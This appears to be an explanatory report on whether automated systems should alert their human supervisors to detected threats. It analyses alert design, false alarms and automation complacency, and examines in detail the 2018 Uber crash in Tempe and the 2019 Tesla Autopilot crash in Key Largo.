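# Should an automated system warn its human supervisor of a threat it has detected? Alerts, suppressed alerts and data logs

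## What a system can do with a threat it has detected

Automated systems monitor for danger in cars, cockpits, hospital wards and computer networks. When such a system detects that harm is likely, it can intervene by itself, alert its human supervisor, log the finding, or do several of these at once. Designers often keep the logging but disable the alert and the intervention, mostly because they fear false alarms. After an accident, investigators may then find a danger in the logs that the supervisor was never told about.

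The best-documented case is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian. The car had withheld emergency braking for one second, and it did not alert the person in the driver's seat at the start of that second. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Aircraft designers have worked for decades on whether a system should alert its supervisor or whether a log is enough. The same question now comes up for cars, hospital software and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user.

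### Detecting, acting, alerting and logging

Detecting a threat requires prediction as well as sensing. A car's radar senses every parked van on a street, but the system detects a threat only when its software predicts that the car will hit a van unless something changes.

Suppose a car is steering and controlling its own speed along a street at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) while its driver supervises. A person steps off the kerb 60 metres ahead, and the software divides the distance by the closing speed to get a time to collision of 60 / 20 = 3 seconds. The car can brake, sound a tone, write an entry in its log, or do any combination of the three. Engineers set each response separately, and the main settings have quite different consequences for the people involved.

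| Brakes | Tone | Log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | The car slows, the driver knows why, and engineers can study the event |
| Off | On | On | The driver has to do the braking |
| On | Off | On | The car slows and the driver has to guess the reason |
| Off | Off | On | The driver learns nothing; an engineer may read about it later |
| Off | On | Off | The driver hears a tone, but nobody can prove afterwards that it sounded |
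| Off | Off | Off | The detection leaves no trace |

Braking and alerting are not perfectly separate, since a driver feels hard braking and will usually look up. But an alert has to come earlier than automatic braking to stop the car in time, because the driver needs time to react. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can slow by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the driver takes one second to press the brake after hearing the tone, which is the interval in the test procedure of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the car travels another 20 metres before it starts to slow. A driver who hears the tone at 60 metres therefore stops with 15 metres to spare.

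If the engineers delay the tone by one second so that the software can check its finding, the person is 40 metres away when the tone sounds. The driver needs 45 metres to stop, so the car hits the person at about 32 km/h. Had the car braked by itself at 40 metres, it would have stopped in time. In this example, the one-second check leaves enough distance for automatic braking but not for a driver responding to an alert. This is also why a warning normally comes before automatic braking, when the software has less evidence.

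### How an alert differs from a log

An alert must be short, because its one recipient is probably busy and it has to work within seconds. The US standard for cars prescribes only a pulsing tone of at least 800 hertz and a steady red symbol. Pilots get somewhat more information. In *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, advises manufacturers that an alert should let the crew identify the problem and work out the right response. For the most urgent dangers, such as approaching ground, it recommends a voice or a tone used only for that danger, so that nobody has to look for an explanation on another display.

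A log can be any length. NTSB investigators used the one from the Tempe car to list the car's speed, the software's changing classification of the pedestrian, her predicted path and the car's planned response over the last ten seconds before the crash. They had time to replay the data and ask the company what an entry meant.

A log can also contain more false detections than a stream of alerts before it stops being useful. Suppose a detector wrongly finds a threat ten times an hour. If each error triggers an alert, the driver hears a tone every six minutes on average, and few drivers would put up with that for a week. If the errors are only logged, an eight-hour shift adds eighty surplus lines, which an engineer can quickly filter out and may even want, because they show where the detector goes wrong.

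People who run large computer services make the same distinction. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* treats alerting, for when something is broken and "somebody needs to fix it right now", as a separate purpose of monitoring from working out afterwards what else happened around the same time. An engineer on the company's alerting service said on a Google podcast that the difference is timing, because a service's owner can look at the graphs whenever a question comes up, but an alert has to arrive while there is still something to do. Rob Ewaschuk advises on-call engineers to send a page to a human only if it is "urgent, important, actionable, and real".

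Some responses fall between alerting the supervisor and only logging the threat. The FAA sorts cockpit alerts into warnings, cautions and advisories. Warnings and cautions need the crew's immediate awareness and must reach at least two senses, while advisories may appear only on a display that pilots scan from time to time. The failure of one sensor among several may warrant no alert. A system can also report one detection to two people. After the Tempe crash, Uber fitted its test cars with a camera system that detected when the person in the driver's seat had looked away for several seconds. It alerted that person immediately and sent a report to the staff member who reviewed the recordings.

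### Who the supervisor is

What a car can do with a threat it has detected depends on its level of automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, defines six levels by the roles the human and the machine have while a feature is on. At Level 0, the human does all the driving. At Level 1, the car takes over either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial automation, the car handles both, but the driver must keep watching the road and correct the car when it errs.

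A Level 2 driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to *Levels of Automation*, an explanation from the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. A plain-language chart from SAE (2022) tells users of Level 2 features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". In SAE's scheme, a driver who stops monitoring the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

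At Level 3, the alert becomes part of the design. The automated driving system performs the whole driving task under certain conditions, and the human need not watch the road but must take over on request. SAE calls this person the fallback-ready user in its table of roles, which appears in Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation*. The alert for the handover is called a takeover request. If it fails to sound, the fallback-ready user has no particular reason to look at the road.

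At Level 4 the system does not need anyone in the car to take over, as long as it stays within the area and conditions it was designed for. Level 5 removes those limits. According to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*, the 2021 edition still allows for some alerts to the occupants of Level 4 cars and defines the role of a remote assistant, who supports the car from elsewhere.

A test car is hard to place in this scheme. NTSB investigators described Uber's system as Level 4 in intent, and its developers were aiming for a car that needs no supervisor. During testing, however, the company relied on a safety driver (the investigators used the term "vehicle operator") whose duties were much closer to Level 2. She had to monitor both the road and the system, spot most dangers unaided, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, note unusual events on a tablet,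 and step in to prevent a collision.

### Collision warning and automatic braking

Many ordinary cars have two functions that respond to a threat ahead. Forward collision warning alerts the driver to an imminent frontal crash but leaves the braking to them. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes itself to prevent the crash or make it less severe. Carmakers commonly use the two in sequence. In the Volvo that Uber converted, the factory system would first alert the driver, then brake if they neither braked nor steered away.

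Neither a warning nor automatic emergency braking makes a car automated in SAE's sense. A warning performs no part of the driving, and emergency braking intervenes only for a moment, so the driver's role stays the same. A carmaker can fit braking without the warning. The standard in the Code of Federal Regulations, which applies to most new light vehicles from September 2029, normally requires a car approaching another vehicle to warn the driver and then brake. But the car need not warn while adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car in front, is on.

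### Suppression, false alarms, nuisance alerts and complacency

Suppression means holding back an action or alert that a detection would otherwise trigger. Uber called its one-second delay in braking "action suppression". Aviation uses the word more narrowly. The FAA calls an alert inhibited if the system prevents it from appearing at all, and suppressed if the crew silences it after noticing it. The difference is large for a supervisor, because a pilot who silences a horn knows that it sounded. The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to show by analysis and tests that delayed or inhibited alerts do not harm safety. When the crew has inhibited an alert manually, it also wants the system to display a clear indication for as long as the inhibition lasts.

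A false alarm is an alert, or a detection, of a threat that does not exist. A missed alarm occurs when the detector fails to find a real threat. A nuisance alert is factually correct but of no use to the person who receives it. For example, a pilot who deliberately flies low over hills in plain view will repeatedly set off the aircraft's terrain warnings. Some pilots silence them. AVweb's news article *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports the FAA's concern that this habit can lead to a crew flying a working aircraft into the ground, especially when the weather worsens. Better sensors will reduce false alarms but do little against nuisance alerts, because the detector lacks information about what the person already knows and intends.

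Automation complacency is the decline in a person's monitoring of an automated system that rarely fails. NTSB investigators, summarising research on industrial control, air traffic control and shipping, noted that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. Making a system more reliable is therefore likely to leave its supervisor less ready when it does fail. The agency concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

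### Reasons for and against an alert

Designers who withhold an alert are usually worried about false alarms. Each one takes the supervisor's attention, and repeated false alarms reduce trust. The FAA says they increase pilots' workload, reduce confidence in the alerting system and worsen reactions to real alerts, which pilots may even ignore. Ewaschuk thinks engineers should lean towards removing noisy alerts, because he considers too much monitoring a harder problem to solve than too little.

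An alert can cause harm even when the threat is real. A sudden tone can startle a driver or draw their eyes to the dashboard just when they should be on the road. The driver may also respond in the wrong way, for instance by swerving into the next lane to avoid something that the car was about to brake for. For aircraft, the FAA advises inhibiting an alert when it could create a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting a response. It also asks designers to rule out any foreseeable way in which pilots might mistake one engine's fire warning for a fire in another engine.

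The main reason to give an alert is that it gives a supervisor who is looking elsewhere whatever time remains to act, and complacency makes such inattention likely. The other reason concerns fairness as much as safety. If the law or an employer will hold someone responsible for stopping an accident, that person should have a reasonable chance to stop it, and a system that detects the danger but only logs it denies them part of that chance. The FAA comes close to making this argument in a sentence that describes the crew as ultimately responsible for the aircraft and treats an alerting system as an essential feature of every flight deck.

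### What the evidence can contribute

Accident reports are the sources closest to the events. They often reproduce the log, so a reader can compare what the software had concluded, at each tenth of a second, with what the supervisor heard. But investigators write them only after something has gone wrong, so they don't show how many useless alerts a suppression rule prevented the rest of the time. A body of theory addresses this trade-off between useless alerts and missed warnings. It calculates when an alert is worth giving from the detector's error rates and the harm each kind of error does, but the estimates of harm have to come from elsewhere.

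In experiments, researchers can isolate causes by changing the share of false alarms or the timing of a takeover request and measuring what people do, but most participants sit in simulators and know that a mistake will hurt no one. Road data cover real crashes in large numbers, but the owners of cars with warnings may drive differently from the owners of cars without them. Hospitals can test alerts more directly by running one detector on all patients and showing its output for only some of them, so that only the alert differs. The evidence on AI agents is newer and consists largely of developers' choices about which detections go to the user, a reviewer or a log. Laws and standards show what regulators require a designer to announce or store, but whether those requirements are good has to be judged from the accidents, experiments and trials.

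## The Tempe crash of 2018: braking withheld for one second, and no alert

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, where there was no crosswalk. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, was approaching in the right-hand through lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit. Its automated driving system had been driving for 19 minutes, with the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

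Most of what investigators know about the last seconds before the crash comes from the car's log. They describe the log in the final report and in a 16-page technical annex, the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The logged speeds are reliable because investigators found that they matched the data from Volvo's factory-fitted recorders. The reasons given for the design come from Uber itself.

### The last six seconds

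The table combines the car's log with video from a camera that faced the driver's seat.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software concluded | What the operator did or heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Nothing yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Still looking down, no alert |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, standing still | Same |
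| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, standing still | Same |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Same |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Same |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, standing still | Same |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Same |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to pass it on the right | Same |
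| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering round it no longer possible; action suppression begins | Same |
| About 1 | – | No change | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Action suppression ends; the car plans to slow down gradually | Hears an alert |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Automated driving switches off | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | Brakes |

The car's radar detected the pedestrian roughly six seconds before the crash, from about 107 metres away, and a headline in MIT Technology Review said the car saw her then. But the software did not predict a collision, and so detected no threat, until 1.2 seconds before impact, when she was about 22 metres away. A rule requiring the car to issue an alert for every threat it detected would therefore have changed nothing before that point.

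### Why the software predicted a collision so late

The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then gave it a goal unless it was "other". For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software predicted the object's path from its goal and its earlier positions. If the classification changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new. Because an "other" object had no goal, the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

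Herzberg was walking from the left side of the road to the right, and a short series of positions would have shown this. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. Whenever it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in, at right angles to her real direction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as a stationary object at the edge of the car's lane and planned to pass on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, that plan no longer worked.

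Even a correct classification might not have been enough for the software to predict that the pedestrian would cross. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use only their movement to predict that they would cross, and only if it classified them as pedestrians continuously. Uber knew that people cross roads in the wrong place and trained its operators on a closed course to look out for jaywalkers. Operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely. The software made no allowance for jaywalking, so Uber was relying on the operator to handle a danger that the company had good reason to expect.

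### How action suppression worked

Uber limited the car's automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) and a jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, of 5 metres per second cubed. If preventing a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and began action suppression. It withheld braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and calculated another path. The operator was supposed to take control during that second if the danger was genuine.

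If the operator did nothing and the hazard remained, the software again calculated whether the car could avoid a collision within the two limits. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed the car to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

This design is odd because the wait led to the weaker response when the danger was real and stayed as it was. By definition, an emergency required more braking than the limits allowed, and at 43 mph a car gets about 19 metres closer to the hazard in one second. The system could therefore brake hard after the wait only if the situation had eased in the meantime, for instance because a pedestrian had moved on or the software had revised its prediction.

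Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The fear was understandable because the system was still under development. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Needless hard braking makes such collisions more likely, though the NTSB does not attribute these 25 to it.

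This reason for withholding the brakes does not explain why the operator heard nothing when the wait began, because a false tone does not itself make the car move abruptly. Uber could have worried that frequent tones would dull the operator's response or startle her into swerving. Judging that worry would require knowing how often the software began action suppression without good cause. The design gave the operator one second to take over but no sign that the second had started, so she could use it only if she had already seen the danger herself.

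### Did the car alert the operator?

Accounts of the crash disagree about whether the system alerted the operator because the NTSB's own reports differ. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 states, "The system is not designed to alert the operator." Fortune (2018) quoted that sentence, and MIT Technology Review reported that Uber had failed to create a way of alerting the operator to brake. The NTSB's final report lists an audible alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

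The two statements are compatible if the earlier one refers to the moment when the software recognised the emergency. No alert sounded then, but one sounded a second later and signalled the gradual slowdown. The earlier statement is wrong as a description of the whole car, which also sounded alerts when it was about to leave its mapped route and when a fault made it hand back control. One of these alerts sounded about 19 minutes before the crash, and Vasquez took the wheel three seconds later. Uber therefore had a working way to alert her but did not use it when action suppression began.

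Investigators also revised other details. According to the preliminary report, the system recognised the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact, and the threshold for emergency braking was 6.5 metres per second squared. That report also gave the impression that the system could never brake hard by itself, but later documents describe a delay followed by a conditional response. The preliminary report states on its first page that its information may change, and the final report is more reliable where the documents differ.

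The late alert could not have helped, because it sounded when the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.18 seconds later, but she had already been looking at the road for most of a second, so she was probably reacting to what she saw.

### What an earlier response could have achieved

The author calculated the figures in this part from the recorded speeds; they are not NTSB findings. The calculations use a deceleration of 0.92 g, or 9.0 metres per second squared, which Tempe police determined the car could achieve on that stretch of road. The author assumes that the brakes reach full force at once, except where Uber's limits apply, and that drivers brake fully after a reaction time of 1.0 or 1.5 seconds.

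When action suppression began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s), about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 9.0 m/s², it needed 19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 metres to stop.

| Response | Distance left when braking begins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes fully at 1.2 seconds | 22 m | Stops with less than 2 m to spare |
| Car brakes at 1.2 seconds, within Uber's limits | 22 m | Hits her at 30 to 35 mph |
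| Alert at 1.2 seconds, driver brakes 1.0 second later | Under 4 m | Hits her at about 36 mph |
| Alert at 2.5 seconds, driver brakes 1.0 second later | 28 m | Stops with 6 m to spare |
| Alert at 2.5 seconds, driver brakes 1.5 seconds later | 18 m | Hits her at about 19 mph |

Immediate full braking might just have stopped the car in time. A lag of 0.1 seconds in the brakes would have used up the margin, and with a lag of 0.2 seconds the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 13 mph instead of 39.

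Removing the one-second wait alone would not have achieved this. Under Uber's limit on jerk, deceleration needed 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. If the software had braked at once within its limits, the car would still have been doing 30 to 35 mph at impact, depending on how much it was already slowing for a right turn at the next junction. The braking limits did about as much to rule out a good outcome as the wait, which has become the best-known feature of the crash.

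An alert at the start of the wait, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have achieved almost nothing. A driver who braked one second after the alert would have reduced the impact speed by about 3 mph. Vasquez would probably have braked later than that. She looked up about a second before impact without any alert, and from then she took nearly a second to turn the wheel and about 1.7 seconds to brake. An alert might have made her look up 0.2 seconds sooner.

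Volvo's own collision warning would have given the alert at 2.5 seconds, according to a simulation by the carmaker. The car was then 48 metres away and travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 metres per second. If the car had kept that speed until the driver braked, she would have stopped in time by reacting within a second. If she had taken half a second longer, the car would have hit Herzberg, but at half the actual impact speed. The value of a warning therefore depended mostly on the 1.3 seconds between Volvo's detection and Uber's.

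All these results are slightly pessimistic because they assume the car had to stop before the point of impact. Herzberg was walking across its path, so the car might have passed behind her if it had arrived a little later.

The NTSB made a related calculation for an attentive driver who needed no alert. Such a driver would probably have noticed Herzberg when the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact and about 74 metres away. Investigators estimated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, and that the driver had 1.9 seconds after the bend to start braking. In effect, they subtracted the stopping time from the time to impact. This understates the time the driver had, because a car slows as it brakes. It would travel about 21 metres in those 2.1 seconds, a distance it covers in little more than one second at full speed.

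Subtracting the stopping distance instead gives the driver about 2.7 seconds after the bend. The NTSB's deadline was too early, so its conclusion that an attentive driver would probably have avoided or softened the crash is better supported than its own figures suggest. Sight-distance tests also support it. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle at the edge of the road when the car was 194 metres from the crash site, though the driver knew what to look for.

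### The warnings that Uber had switched off or removed

Uber had arranged for the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. According to the NTSB, Uber and Volvo gave two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting braking commands. The second reason does not justify disabling the warning, which sends no command to the brakes. Radar interference could have affected both the warning and the braking, but Uber fixed this after the crash by changing the frequency of its own radars.

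Because the Volvo functions were off, the module that would normally have recorded their activity had no data on them. Investigators could read in Uber's log what Uber's software had determined, but they had to use simulation to estimate what Volvo's would have determined.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, changing Herzberg's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. The system recognised a collision course at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. Even with no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

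These results are probably somewhat favourable to Volvo. The company was assessing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The final report gives 43 mph as the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians, and the test car was going slightly faster for most of the approach. However, physical tests support the simulation's results. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided it or slowed significantly before hitting it.

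Until the autumn of 2017, Uber also put a second operator in each test car. One operator watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat and noted anything unusual on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, Uber merged the two jobs, which let it put more cars on the road. The NTSB considered the second operator a safeguard who could spot hazards and whose presence reminded the driver of her duties. A colleague in the passenger seat would also have had a good chance of noticing that Vasquez was watching television.

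A camera recorded Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the console for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same road as the crash and about 23 minutes before it. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Anyone who had watched a few minutes of the footage could have seen that the car had no effective supervisor.

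Uber's managers told investigators that they spot-checked such recordings infrequently, usually after a report of misconduct. Checks between April 2017 and February 2018 still identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

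Video from a previous shift could have given Uber this information days before the software could have detected Herzberg, leaving time to act. Getting it this way would also not have depended on the software recognising a pedestrian.

### What the NTSB concluded and what Uber changed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. It also cited two further factors: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

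The agency wrote that briefly holding back a planned manoeuvre, known as action suppression, "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because a system in development will make errors. It objected to Uber combining suppression with other choices. Uber also chose not to brake hard just to soften a crash, disabled Volvo's system and relied on one person to make up for all of it. None of the report's 19 findings mentions the missing alert at the start of the wait. That omission is defensible for this crash, because a driver could have done little with the alert. If a system detected a hazard three or four seconds ahead, however, withholding the alert could lead to a death that the alert would have prevented.

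Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with a different design. It had shortened action suppression in steps and then removed it. The car now brakes in an emergency even if it can only reduce the force of the collision, and the limit on jerk is four times as high. With these changes and the old limit on deceleration, the arithmetic above gives an impact speed in Tempe of about 23 mph. Volvo's warning and automatic braking stay on. The software also keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and allows for pedestrians who cross between junctions. Uber reran the crash with a version from September 2018 and reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

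Uber told investigators that false alarms had not increased since it removed the one-second wait. This weakens the original case for suppression only slightly, because Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph and had improved the rest of the software at the same time. It may have needed fewer safeguards against false braking because the new software made fewer mistakes.

Uber also brought back the second operator and installed the gaze camera that alerts both the driver and a supervisor. This alert would have been more likely to help in Tempe than one at the start of action suppression. Vasquez began her last long glance away from the road six seconds before impact. The NTSB says only that the alert is triggered by looking away for "several seconds". If the trigger was three seconds, the chime would have sounded about three seconds before impact, slightly earlier than Volvo's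 warning. It would also have sounded several times in the preceding minutes, and her supervisor would have received a report each time. With a five-second trigger, the chime would have sounded just as she was looking up on her own.

### The criminal case and the "moral crumple zone"

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had previously worked with Uber, so Polk, the attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County, reviewed the case (Polk, 2019). In her letter returning it, she concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (quoted in Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). She recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further (Insurance Journal, *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash*, 2019). The police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable".

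Vasquez told NTSB investigators that she was attending to the car's tablet just before the crash and that neither of her phones was in use. But the tablet had registered no touches since she restarted the automated system 19 minutes earlier, and her account with a video service had streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

Prosecutors charged the backup driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*), and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Her offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

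In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can end up taking most of the blame for an automated system's failure, even if they had little control over what it did. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

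Much about the Tempe crash fits her description. Uber removed the second operator and the Volvo warning, gave no alert when its software withheld the brakes, and rarely checked whether its operators were watching the road. It left Vasquez alone with a task that people are known to do badly, and prosecutors charged only her. The law-journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly in such a situation.

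The obvious reply is that she was streaming a television show, although Uber's rules forbade using a phone at the wheel and Uber had trained her for three weeks. Her job was to watch the road, not to respond instantly to an alert, and an attentive driver would have had at least two seconds to begin braking. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for her to use, so its absence makes little difference to this reply.

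The reply convincingly rebuts any claim that Vasquez was helpless. She had far more control over the outcome than Elish assumes an operator has. The reply is a much weaker defense of Uber. The NTSB treated prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that everything about the crash was predictable except its exact time and place. An employer that can predict such a lapse has a duty to guard against it, whether or not the employee is also at fault. Polk decided only that there was no basis for prosecuting the company.

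## Other accidents compared: what the system knew, what the operator was told, what was recorded

The safety driver in Tempe was a trained employee testing a prototype. In the next three crashes, members of the public were driving production cars with partial automation switched on. A fourth accident, a midair collision over the Potomac River, involved professional crews and an alerting system that airliners have carried for decades.

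We can compare the accidents by what the system detected and when, what the operator heard or saw, what the system recorded, and who obtained the record. The three car crashes differ a good deal on these points.

| | Key Largo, 2019 | San Antonio, 2024 | Philadelphia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car detected | A parked car at about 52 m, a pedestrian at about 35 m | Unknown, but the car never requested braking | A stopped car, 0.4 seconds before impact |
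| Alerts to the driver | Five in the last 75 seconds, about his driving | Two, about looking away, the last 8 seconds before impact | One, about looking away, 26 seconds before impact; possibly a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds |
| What the car recorded | Camera data and the software's detections | Speed and gaze, but nothing from the module that logs forward detections | Speed, gaze and two seconds of forward detections |
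| Who obtained the record | Tesla within moments, the victims' lawyers after five and a half years | Federal investigators, with the carmaker's help | Federal investigators, with the carmaker's help |

### Key Largo, 2019: a parked car detected in "shadow mode"

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The road ended there, and Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing on the far side beside a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which then struck the couple, according to a pre-trial order from the U.S. District Court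 for the Southern District of Florida. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

The best evidence of what the car detected is a file Tesla calls a collision snapshot, which holds camera and software data from around the time of a crash. The victims' lawyers had it made into an annotated video for the jury. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui of the Washington Post, describes the video. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian at about 116 feet (35 metres). It plans a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the couple's vehicle and failed to alert the driver.

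In a motion asking the court to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) agreed that the car had detected the Tahoe and had correctly identified it as a hazard outside the lane. But it said the detection came from a "shadow mode", which gathered data for developing future features and had no connection to the brakes or steering. The car's active functions, collision warning and automatic emergency braking, responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. Tesla said this was industry practice in 2019 and matched the tests of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

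A rule based on lanes works badly where a road ends. The Tahoe was outside the lane because the lane had ended, and the car was heading straight for the Tahoe. It is less clear than either side suggested whether the software had detected a threat, in the sense of predicting a collision. The software had classified an object as a hazard, but its planned path ran through that object, which suggests that it hadn't predicted a collision.

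Tesla's main defence was that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking for at least the last twenty seconds. This is a good reason for a car not to brake, because drivers sometimes need to overrule it. But as in Tempe, it does not explain why the car gave no warning, and a driver who accelerates towards a parked car has quite possibly not seen it.

Only Tesla's argument about false alarms addresses why there was no warning tone. Tesla said that responding to objects outside the lane would make cars react to phantom threats and teach drivers to ignore warnings. That is plausible, since a car passes parked vehicles on almost every street. But Tesla gave no false-alarm rate at the time, although a shadow mode is a good way to measure one.

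### Whether an alert would have helped McGee

At 62 mph, the car covered the 52 metres to the Tahoe in just under 1.9 seconds. With the braking force assumed for Tempe, it would have needed about 43 metres to stop, so immediate automatic braking might have prevented the crash. An alert would have helped much less. A driver who braked one second after a tone would have hit the Tahoe at about 41 mph. One who took 1.5 seconds, which seems more likely for someone searching for a phone, would have hit it at about 54 mph.

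Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the snapshot showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been paying attention. McGee did have time, but mostly before the car's first detection. He had driven the road dozens of times and knew about the stop sign, and there were signs and reflectors where the road ended.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, also complained that the car never warned McGee that the road was ending. This is a stronger point than the one about the Tahoe, because such an alert could have come several seconds earlier and would not have required the car to recognise a parked vehicle in the dark. Tesla says that Autopilot followed lane markings with its cameras and was not built around maps, so the car may have lacked the information to give this warning. But Tesla also says it had flagged Card Sound Road for reduced speed, so it had at least some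 information about that road.

McGee received other alerts. By Tesla's count, the car sounded one audible alert to put his hands on the wheel and displayed four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact. One visual warning was that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. All the alerts concerned his driving or the state of the system, and he could see the visual ones only while looking at the display.

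For the last twenty seconds, the car continuously detected McGee holding the wheel, which satisfied its test of attention. Tesla treats this as proof that he had taken control. He was holding the wheel with one hand and searching for his phone with the other, so he passed the test without paying attention to the road. A camera pointed at his face could have detected this, but Tesla says only four cars used one at the time.

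### How the collision snapshot disappeared and came back

The car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla immediately after the crash. After Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. Marking a file for deletion does not erase it straight away, but other data may overwrite it at any time.

About two months later, David Riso, the Florida Highway Patrol's homicide investigator, took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied data from the one that ran the central screen and told him the data was corrupted. The snapshot was on the other computer, the Autopilot unit. The technician later attested that he had never switched that unit on, but Tesla withdrew his statement after finding evidence that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. An expert for the plaintiffs said switching the unit on was risky because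 it could start a software update that would overwrite the files.

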